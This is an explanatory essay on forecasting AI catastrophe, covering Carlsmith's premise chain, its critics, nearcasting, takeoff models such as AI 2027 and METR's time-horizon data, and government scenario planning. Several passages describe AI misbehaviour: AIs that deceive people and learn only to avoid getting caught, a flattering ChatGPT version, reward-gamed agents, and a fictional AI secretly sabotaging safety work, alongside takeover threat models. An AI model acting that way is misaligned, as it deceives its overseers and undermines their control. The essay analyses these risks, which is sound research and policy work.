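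Researchers can also collect evidence about individual premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, with some changes. For example, it adds the claim that some systems will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this knowledge, but they can't test whether humanity will be disempowered by 2070.

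### Why the estimate doubled

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10 percent. The note gives no reasons, but greater confidence that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 can't explain the whole increase. Even certainty about that premise would have raised the product only to 7.9 percent, or slightly under 10 with two percentage points added for other kinds of takeover. So he had probably become more worried about at least one of the later premises.

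Carlsmith describes a related change of mind in a 2023 essay. For years he had accepted the arguments intellectually, but his gut feeling was that life would carry on as normal, and he had treated that feeling as evidence. Then he tried the new language models and was suddenly alarmed, although he had expected models to improve about that fast. He concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected things he already knew, and he now gives its optimism less weight.

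The essay also includes a rule that anyone with a low estimate can apply to themselves. If your probabilities are consistent, you should give no more than a 50 percent chance that your estimate will ever double, and no more than a 10 percent chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Someone at 5 percent in April 2021 should therefore have given at most even odds of ever reaching 10 percent. Carlsmith reached 10 percent in 13 months. This doesn't prove that 5 percent was a mistake, since events with even odds often happen, but he writes that he has been saying "oops" about various things.

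### How far the reviewers differed

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report and asked each reviewer for their own probabilities. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* states that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, contains the responses of reviewers who agreed to publication, including some added over the next two years. The 12 public reviewers include Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, and several philosophers and AI researchers.

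Their estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. The higher figure is almost four million times the lower one. If they had written only "a serious risk" or "a remote risk", readers could not have known how far apart they were.

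The arithmetic also shows roughly where they disagree. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so Soares could only get above 77 percent by putting every premise above 77 percent. His largest differences with Carlsmith must be over alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which Carlsmith put at 40 percent each. Thorstad's number requires an average of about 8 percent across all six premises, or one or two premises extremely close to zero.

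In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report clear and well-reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent, but thought that number was "much too low". He also objected that requiring six premises to all be true makes catastrophe look like the unusual outcome, when one could just as well list everything that has to go right for people to stay in control. Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, made a similar complaint. Carlsmith replied that a takeover could happen even if one of his premises were false, for instance if someone built an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. But he didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk, and he asked anyone who disagreed to describe the ones he had missed.

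Some of the disagreement may only be about wording. One critic mocked the report for giving just an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, but the premise is about strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties. Carlsmith admitted that his premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market, so two reviewers could assign different probabilities to the same premise because they read it differently.

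### Thorstad's criticism of the middle premises

Thorstad has since developed his objections to the premises about alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking in a June 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Both premises rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all want it. Thorstad argues that this idea combines three claims, and that people usually give evidence only for the weakest one.

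The weakest claim is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore try to get it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Wanting some power doesn't imply wanting that much, since most people want some but very few want to rule the world.

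Supporters of the strongest claim usually point to misaligned training. A developer might reward the wrong thing, as when an AI rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Or an AI might learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training, as when a system trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but thinks they show only that some misalignment is likely. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but a takeover requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or that cares so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway.

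He also argues that modern language models are much less likely to make such mistakes than the simple systems in the examples, because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The distinction between the three claims is useful, but the chatbot test is weak evidence. An AI that understood morality but didn't care about it would give the same answer, as would one that had learned which answers people like. Thorstad's strongest claim is stronger than Carlsmith's premises. They require only that some deployed systems seek power and that the combined effects disempower humanity, so no single AI has to want to rule the world. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't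 establish the claim. Carlsmith might agree, since he gave the alignment premise only a 40 percent chance of being true. To lower that to almost zero, a critic needs positive reasons to expect alignment to work, and Thorstad's come mainly from how well current models understand instructions.

### A five-stage estimate and the replies to it

A more recent chain comes from the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's thesis is its title. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the danger is real but that humanity has five chances to escape it, and gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

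- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default (70 percent).
- Researchers find better alignment methods that work (70 percent).
- The AIs do something alarming before they are strong enough to win, and people shut them down (60 percent).
- The AIs turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

The probability that all five stages fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls this insanely high for something that could kill everyone, and estimates a further chance of about 8 percent that people will use AI to cause a comparable disaster. Bentham's Bulldog used to give the last stage a 30 percent chance of success, but lowered it to 20 percent after learning that a powerful AI could probably run on a personal computer.

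Bentham's Bulldog's estimate looks close to Carlsmith's 5 percent, but Carlsmith's covers the period up to 2070, while Bentham's Bulldog sets no deadline. They also disagree about alignment, where Bentham's Bulldog gives only a 9 percent chance that both ordinary training and better methods fail.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to the stages one at a time. He first asked the blogger what each stage meant and learned, for example, that the 10 percent chance of never building superintelligence included a worldwide ban. The book's authors are campaigning for such a ban, so Harms argued that if a ban saved the world, that would show they were right about the danger.

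Harms disagrees with Bentham's Bulldog mainly about ordinary training. The blogger argued that today's models are friendly, and that developers who penalise takeover attempts should expect to see few of them. Harms thinks that even today's models aren't aligned, and that they look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. Training on human approval rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear, and he gave the example of a version of ChatGPT that became a flatterer for this reason. He later added that the blogger may have been relying on standard alignment methods in general, not just training on human approval, in which case much of this reply may not address the blogger's argument.

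Harms accused the blogger of counting the same evidence twice in the stage on better alignment methods. The blogger's reasons for optimism there included shaping the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. But this stage only matters if ordinary training has already failed, and ordinary training would include both. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91 percent chance of success, which is the same as the two estimates combined but sounds much bolder.

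Harms thought the 60 percent for a shutdown was "insanely overconfident". For a shutdown to happen, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. Bentham's Bulldog had pointed to the backlash against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but as Harms observed, the world didn't close its reactors. On whether AIs could win, Harms argued that those at this stage would not have caused enough alarm to be stopped, so they could get money, human helpers and access to laboratories.

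The chain makes it easy to see that some of these replies matter more than others. If Harms is right about the shutdown and the other numbers stay the same, the estimate rises from 2.6 percent to a little over 4 percent. If someone instead gives alignment a 50 percent chance of working by any method, the estimate rises to about 14 percent. So the argument about Chernobyl matters less, and the two of them should focus on whether the good behaviour of current models is evidence about stronger ones, which Harms expects to be the hardest disagreement to settle.

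He would prefer to replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. That would avoid the double counting, but it would also put most of what he and Bentham's Bulldog disagree about into a single number. He also needed the five-stage version to find the problems he criticized.

### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, proposed a method he called nearcasting, which lies between a premise chain and a story. The forecaster assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, then works out what the main actors would do. The name comes from "nowcasting", in which election analysts estimate who would win if the vote were held today.

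Karnofsky's nearcast describes an imaginary company called Magma and takes most of its assumptions from an analysis by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It trains its systems on a wide range of tasks by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and it can't see much of what goes on inside them. It is far enough ahead, or its rivals are cautious enough, that it can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety. Karnofsky then asks what Magma could do in that time to make its AI less likely to be misaligned, and what it should use the AI for when other companies are close behind and might be less careful.

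He has used the same approach to write stories about failure and success. In one failure story, companies find that their AIs sometimes deceive people, so they train them not to, and incidents fall. One employee worries that the AIs have only learned not to get caught. A colleague points to the chart of incidents and says that if the company stops, a less careful competitor will carry on. In his more hopeful account, fairly simple measures are enough for AIs of roughly human ability, such as training some AIs to find evidence that others are dangerous. The safe systems then greatly outnumber the unsafe ones and help people deal with whatever comes next.

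A nearcast needs far fewer invented events than AI 2027, but unlike a premise chain it includes people who make decisions. Karnofsky also argued that it focuses on the cases where thinking ahead is most valuable, because if transformative AI comes soon, the world will look much like today's and people will have little time to react. Forecasters can repeat the exercise every few years to see which of their conclusions hold up. He presented this as one of the few ways to learn from experience in this field, without claiming it was a good one.

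Parts of his nearcast are already out of date. It describes training centred on human feedback, but Harms notes that companies now spend most of their computing power on other methods, including feedback from AIs and tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The starting assumption also excludes many possible futures. If the world still looks normal a year before transformative AI, the change must then be very fast, and Karnofsky thought this was a key way reality would probably differ from his scenario. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two possible paths. In one, AI research speeds up out of public view, and AGI arrives while governments and other institutions are much as they are now. This is close to the nearcast, and it makes preparing to automate safety research especially important. In the other, AI transforms the economy first. By the time anyone can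 build AGI, AI is a far bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. A plan for Magma might be useless there, because it depends on regulators, voters and armies being much as they are today. A nearcast is also of little use if transformative AI is decades away or comes from a very different kind of training.

### What the premises leave out

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate would be the same whether all the risk fell in the 2030s or in the 2060s. A government deciding what to do this year and a researcher choosing between a quick fix and a twenty-year project both need to know when the risk falls. The premises also don't specify how quickly events unfold. The trillion dollars of damage might come in the same week that humanity loses control, or years earlier, which would leave time for laws and treaties.

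The largest gap in these arguments is how people would react. Carlsmith wrote that a world struggling with misaligned AIs is hard to analyse in detail because it involves so many actors and feedback loops. He uses one number, the 40 percent for disempowerment, to cover everything that governments, companies and the public might do after a trillion-dollar disaster. Bentham's Bulldog similarly gives a single figure for whether people would shut down AIs that had done something alarming. Harms thinks that after an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, governments would more likely ban civilian research on superintelligence and then race one another to build it themselves. The warning would then have made things worse, and estimating how likely that is requires thinking through which government would move first and how its rivals would respond.

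## The case for modelling the takeoff in numbers

Carlsmith's premises give the odds of a catastrophe but not the time between the first AI that can do AI research and the first superintelligence. In AI 2027, that gap is less than a year. If that is right, a government that only takes notice when AI automates research has time to pass perhaps one law before superintelligence arrives. If the gap is a decade, the government has time to try a policy and replace it if it fails.

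Takeoff modellers try to calculate that gap with equations because people are bad at guessing how feedback loops turn out. Two assumptions that sound equally reasonable can lead to very different takeoffs, one lasting 20 months and the other 12 years.

### How the feedback works

AI progress in these models comes from more computing power, or compute, for training AI and running experiments; more research labour, which increasingly includes AIs; and better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. Modellers usually combine chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. If a company gets ten times as many chips and makes its algorithms ten times as efficient, it has a hundred times as much effective compute. Each milestone, such as an AI that can do all of a company's coding, then corresponds to some level of effective compute.

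Better AI does more of the research labour, the research produces better algorithms, and those produce better AI. Two things limit this feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Experiments also need chips, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same computers.

A simple version of the core equation is

$$g = k\,R\,S^{-1/r}$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, the amount of ability a fixed set of chips yields, and it starts at 1. Its growth rate is $g$, research effort is $R$, and $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The important symbol is $r$, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total effort ever spent on research doubles. Because $S$ has a negative exponent, the same effort achieves less as the software improves.

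Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company can't get any more chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $S$, and the equation becomes

$$g = k\,S^{\,1-1/r}$$

Growth speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

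| Returns to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ = 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| $r$ = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| $r$ = 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | about 12 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With $r$ at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that $S$ becomes infinite after about 20.5 months. Real software must reach some limit first, so a realistic model needs a ceiling. With $r$ at 0.8, progress keeps slowing unless the company gets more chips. The feedback is also weaker in the years before AI does all the research, because people still set part of the pace.

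### From the brain to the time horizon

A modeller also has to decide how much effective compute an AI needs to do the research. For a long time the usual yardstick was the human brain. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a system comparable to a brain, then projected when better chips and algorithms would make that training possible. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

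Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 kept the brain as a yardstick and added a feedback loop. Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20 percent of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating his model with newer data moves its date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

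By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate a measure closer to the ability they cared about, because METR had published its time horizons. AI 2027 based its timelines model on them.

### The attack on AI 2027's model

That model estimated when the 80 percent time horizon, then 15 minutes, would be long enough for a superhuman coder. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published a very long critique, objecting to the choice of numbers and arguing that the model's structure also had little justification.

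Critics objected mainly to the curve. The forecasters put about 40 percent of their probability on a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the next about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then wherever it starts. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035, presumably because the runs with an ordinary exponential depend on the starting point.

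titotal accepted that a curve with this flaw could still be a decent approximation for a few years, but wanted evidence for it. There was little. The forecasters gave the 10 percent figure no range of uncertainty. One of their reasons was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, since an AI can learn from far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. METR also had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data closely. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

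The critique found similar problems elsewhere in the model:

- Run backwards, the equation for AI's help with research implied that progress was already about two thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at 3 to 30 percent.
- In the version of the model that the team preferred, the write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on a research engineering benchmark. The simulation didn't use that curve. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
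- Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. The other thought six weeks would do.

AI 2027 included a chart in which a curve rises through METR's data towards a superhuman coder in 2027. The chart showed one AI system's horizon as 30 minutes when METR had measured 15, and it left out the two oldest systems. Its caption gave a different rate of speed-up from the one in the simulations. The team had drawn the curve rather than generating it with their forecasting model, and Lifland explained that it was meant to give a "rough sense" of the forecast. When he compared it with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it didn't represent them. By then, two members of the team had plotted new AI systems on versions of the chart and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast.

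### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, dropped one of his arguments for the superexponential curve and promised to correct the write-up, though he still disagreed with titotal about method. The larger corrections came in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. While building it, the team found that the old model didn't properly account for diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever. This amounts to deleting the term $S^{-1/r}$ from the equation above. The AI Futures Project writes that it hadn't realised it was making this assumption. It also found a bug in how it had estimated how much AIs less capable than a superhuman coder would help.

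With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gives December 2031. About two of the five added years come from giving earlier AIs a smaller effect on research. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about one year, the limited supply of compute for experiments adds another, and revised estimates of other numbers add the last. The team judged that better modelling had changed its views more than all the new evidence about AI since April.

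This admission is awkward for anyone who had relied on the first model's dates. But one commenter, who had spent more than a decade in technology forecasting, thought critics were judging the model by the wrong standard. In this commenter's experience, most published forecasts of new technologies are dreadful, and AI 2027 was easily in the best 1 percent. People who simply believe the conclusions of such reports tend to regret it. They do better to use the model to explore how different assumptions change the results, and clearly marked guesses can be more useful for that than a close fit to scarce data.

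The defence is good for readers who open the model and change the numbers. From the list of corrections, for example, a sceptic can learn that leaving out experiment compute changed the forecast by about a year. The defence is much weaker for the far larger number of people who saw only the chart. The model gave a median of December 2028, but Lifland put his own at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he didn't know about. He later thought this had been wise.

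Sarma and colleagues argue that influential takeoff models should get the kind of hostile, independent testing that climate and economic models get. titotal did this test unpaid and in spare time.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The new model divides the transition into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an AI would need to do this, and the model converts it into a level of effective compute and calculates when the company will reach that level. Shortages of chips, energy, money or skilled people can slow METR's trend, and help from AI can speed it up. The forecaster can also choose whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

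An Automated Coder carries out experiments quickly, but someone still has to decide which ones to run. The second stage is about research taste, the modellers' term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human in taste and makes human researchers obsolete. How long this stage takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much the faster coding helps when chips are scarce.

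In the third stage, the AIs improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or stall. More coding ability helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments, so the result depends mostly on research taste, the AIs' skill at choosing which experiments to run. If this skill improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

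The modellers estimate that balance from three quantities: how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than typical ones do, how fast AI research taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nobody has a long record of that taste in AIs, so for the second quantity they looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures.

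The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. With Lifland's settings, taste alone wouldn't make successive doublings faster in the median case. Each would take 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.8 in the simple equation. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027's takeoff model, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 2. So the 12-year and 20-month rows of the table are both within the range that the modellers take seriously, although growing compute makes takeoff in the full model faster than taste alone would.

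Lifland's version of the model gives a 26 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 percent in his personal forecast because the model doesn't include AIs that design chips, build hardware or expand the economy. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, therefore thinks its very fast takeoff is possible but doesn't expect it.

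titotal's complaint about complexity still applies to the new model, which has more adjustable numbers than the old one, many of them admittedly intuitive guesses. The new model also keeps the superexponential trend as the default. Daniel Kokotajlo prefers that trend because AIs should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, at which point the horizon would have no limit. According to the earlier model's write-up, though, success rates may keep falling as tasks get longer, so that the horizon stays finite. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to a plain exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years. If he also assumes that horizons double every four months, the delay shrinks to about one year.

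In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The team now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the amount above 1. If that amount doubles each year from 0.5, for example, engineers go from 1.5 times their normal speed to 2, then 3, then 5. This measure is closer to what the model describes, but outsiders can't easily observe it.

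### What METR's time horizons pin down

The best-measured number in these models is the current speed of improvement. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Earlier METR data had already led the AI Futures Project to shorten its estimates of the doubling time in April, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

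The doubling time also changes little under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for METR often having only a few human attempts at a task, or none that succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the longer tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

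The horizons are much less certain. In the same reanalysis, a plausible error in the human times moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They were especially uncertain early in 2026, when the best models could do nearly everything in METR's old set of tasks. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

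Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the line to month-long tasks has to assume that no similar change in difficulty lies ahead.

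Modellers still have to judge, without a measurement, what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In the April update, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the whole scale is misleading. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only delay the Automated Coder, by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, and if that continues, the real doubling time is longer than METR's.

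The second and third stages of the AI Futures Model depend on research taste, which is harder still to measure because nobody can check automatically whether a research direction was a good choice. METR now includes some tasks that test this skill. Newsroom America describes one in which AIs designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, although in a year their rating of the best models has risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR thinks trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.

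### How much AI already speeds up research

Until recently, forecasters had poor evidence on how much AI helps its own developers. METR had run controlled trials in which programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. A follow-up suggested a speed-up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the method had stopped working because some programmers didn't want to work without AI, so they refused to take part or held back tasks.

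In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

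Forecasters used this figure within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and moved their forecasts earlier. The figure also matters for company policy, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

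But a speed-up of 1.7 today is compatible with very different values of $r$. The assessment measures how much extra research effort AI contributes now, whereas $r$ determines how progress changes as the software improves and ideas get harder to find. In Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to track the speed-up over several generations of AI and separately estimate how much chips are limiting research.

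METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The data on unreleased models also makes it harder to argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at public models could still have argued this. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a modeller would most want. The assessment states that the public version omits most of its most informative evidence, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have METR's conclusion about bottlenecks but no number to enter in an equation.

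The speed-up may also be narrower than the headline figure suggests. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. It cautions that those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train AIs directly on the tasks. If taste is improving more slowly, AI could double the pace of well-specified work and still leave people deciding what to work on.

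### What the equations leave out

Some omissions are technical, and modellers can roughly adjust for them. For example, the AI Futures Model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland moves his forecast dates later partly because data might run short.

The model has no variable for what the AIs want. An honest AI and one secretly working towards a takeover would produce the same curve if they were equally good at research. In AI 2027, the signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work lead to the story's most important decision, but a takeoff model could represent Agent-4 only as a very fast researcher.

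Decisions by companies and governments are missing too, although they can change the speed of takeoff as much as any technical factor. When the committee in AI 2027 votes against Agent-4, for example, the company ends up with a replacement that speeds up research far less. Lifland and colleagues therefore make their November forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. A modeller can study a treaty by cutting the model's supply of compute from a chosen date and calculating how long this delays superintelligence, but needs another method to judge whether governments would sign the treaty, and in time.

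## Views that decline the choice

Scenario writers and takeoff modellers both try to work out what is likely to happen. Some people who think about advanced AI consider that the wrong goal. Government planners often write several contrasting futures and prepare for all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict the path to superintelligence, but that where the path ends is easy to predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather help society cope with surprises than try to foresee them.

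### Preparing for several futures at once

In the autumn of 2023, British officials were preparing to host an international summit on AI safety. They had to think about policy for the AI of 2030 without knowing what it would be able to do. To help them, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios, which it published in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024).

GO-Science first looked for critical uncertainties, which are very important factors that could develop in several ways. After consulting more than 70 experts for this and a companion paper, it chose five: how capable AI is, how freely people can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each scenario combines different values of these factors. The table gives GO-Science's scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

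| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| How easily people can get it | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| How safe it is | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| How widely people use it | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| How well countries cooperate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

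None of the scenarios includes new British policy, because GO-Science wanted officials to add their own and see how it performed. A law that binds only the companies that build AI might work in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where technology companies control the systems, but it would fail in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where anyone can download a powerful model and change it. GO-Science concluded from cases like this that laws may need to cover anyone who develops or uses such a model. Officials can also choose a future they want and work backwards to plan the steps towards it. A few measures looked useful in all five scenarios, such as reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely, and working with other countries.

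The five scenarios aren't a fair sample of what might happen. GO-Science deliberately left out any mostly pleasant future because it wanted to give officials problems to solve. None of the scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, so officials can't use them to plan for a world in which the great powers get along.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more systematic method for *The future of AI*, its 2025 set of five scenarios. CFG started with 25 features of the world that could change an important decision. It then removed those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how well AI can work by itself. This left nine features, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems, and whether the major powers have signed a binding safety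 agreement.

CFG treated each of the nine features as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible worlds. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed that the United States and China wouldn't enter an all-out AI race unless AI could automate research, which ruled out 128 worlds. The team grouped the rest into about ten storylines and wrote them out year by year. Twenty outside experts, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, commented on drafts. CFG had first assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but after hearing from the experts it added an ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without war.

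The finished set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each. In Plateau, AI progress slows during 2026, and the leading company bets on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI shares crash, but cheap open models spread through everyday life and do little harm. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival then releases a similar model that anyone can download. By December 2027 a group of researchers has broken its safeguards, and hackers use altered copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. A European government that had built its public services on open models would look wise in the first ending, but reckless in the second unless it had also paid for better cyber defences.

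Planners have two good reasons to work this way. Convergence Analysis points out that forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and that the transition to transformative AI has no such record. Combinations of features can also matter in ways that single features don't. Most people worried about AI would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but they might want it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy. They would miss this if they considered timing and alignment separately.

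### What RAND recommends, and the problem of money

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view in their review for RAND. They rate forecasters' specific dates for AGI as unreliable, and advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one number. Defence planners already work this way, preparing for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such an event is plausible, would matter enormously and takes preparation to handle.

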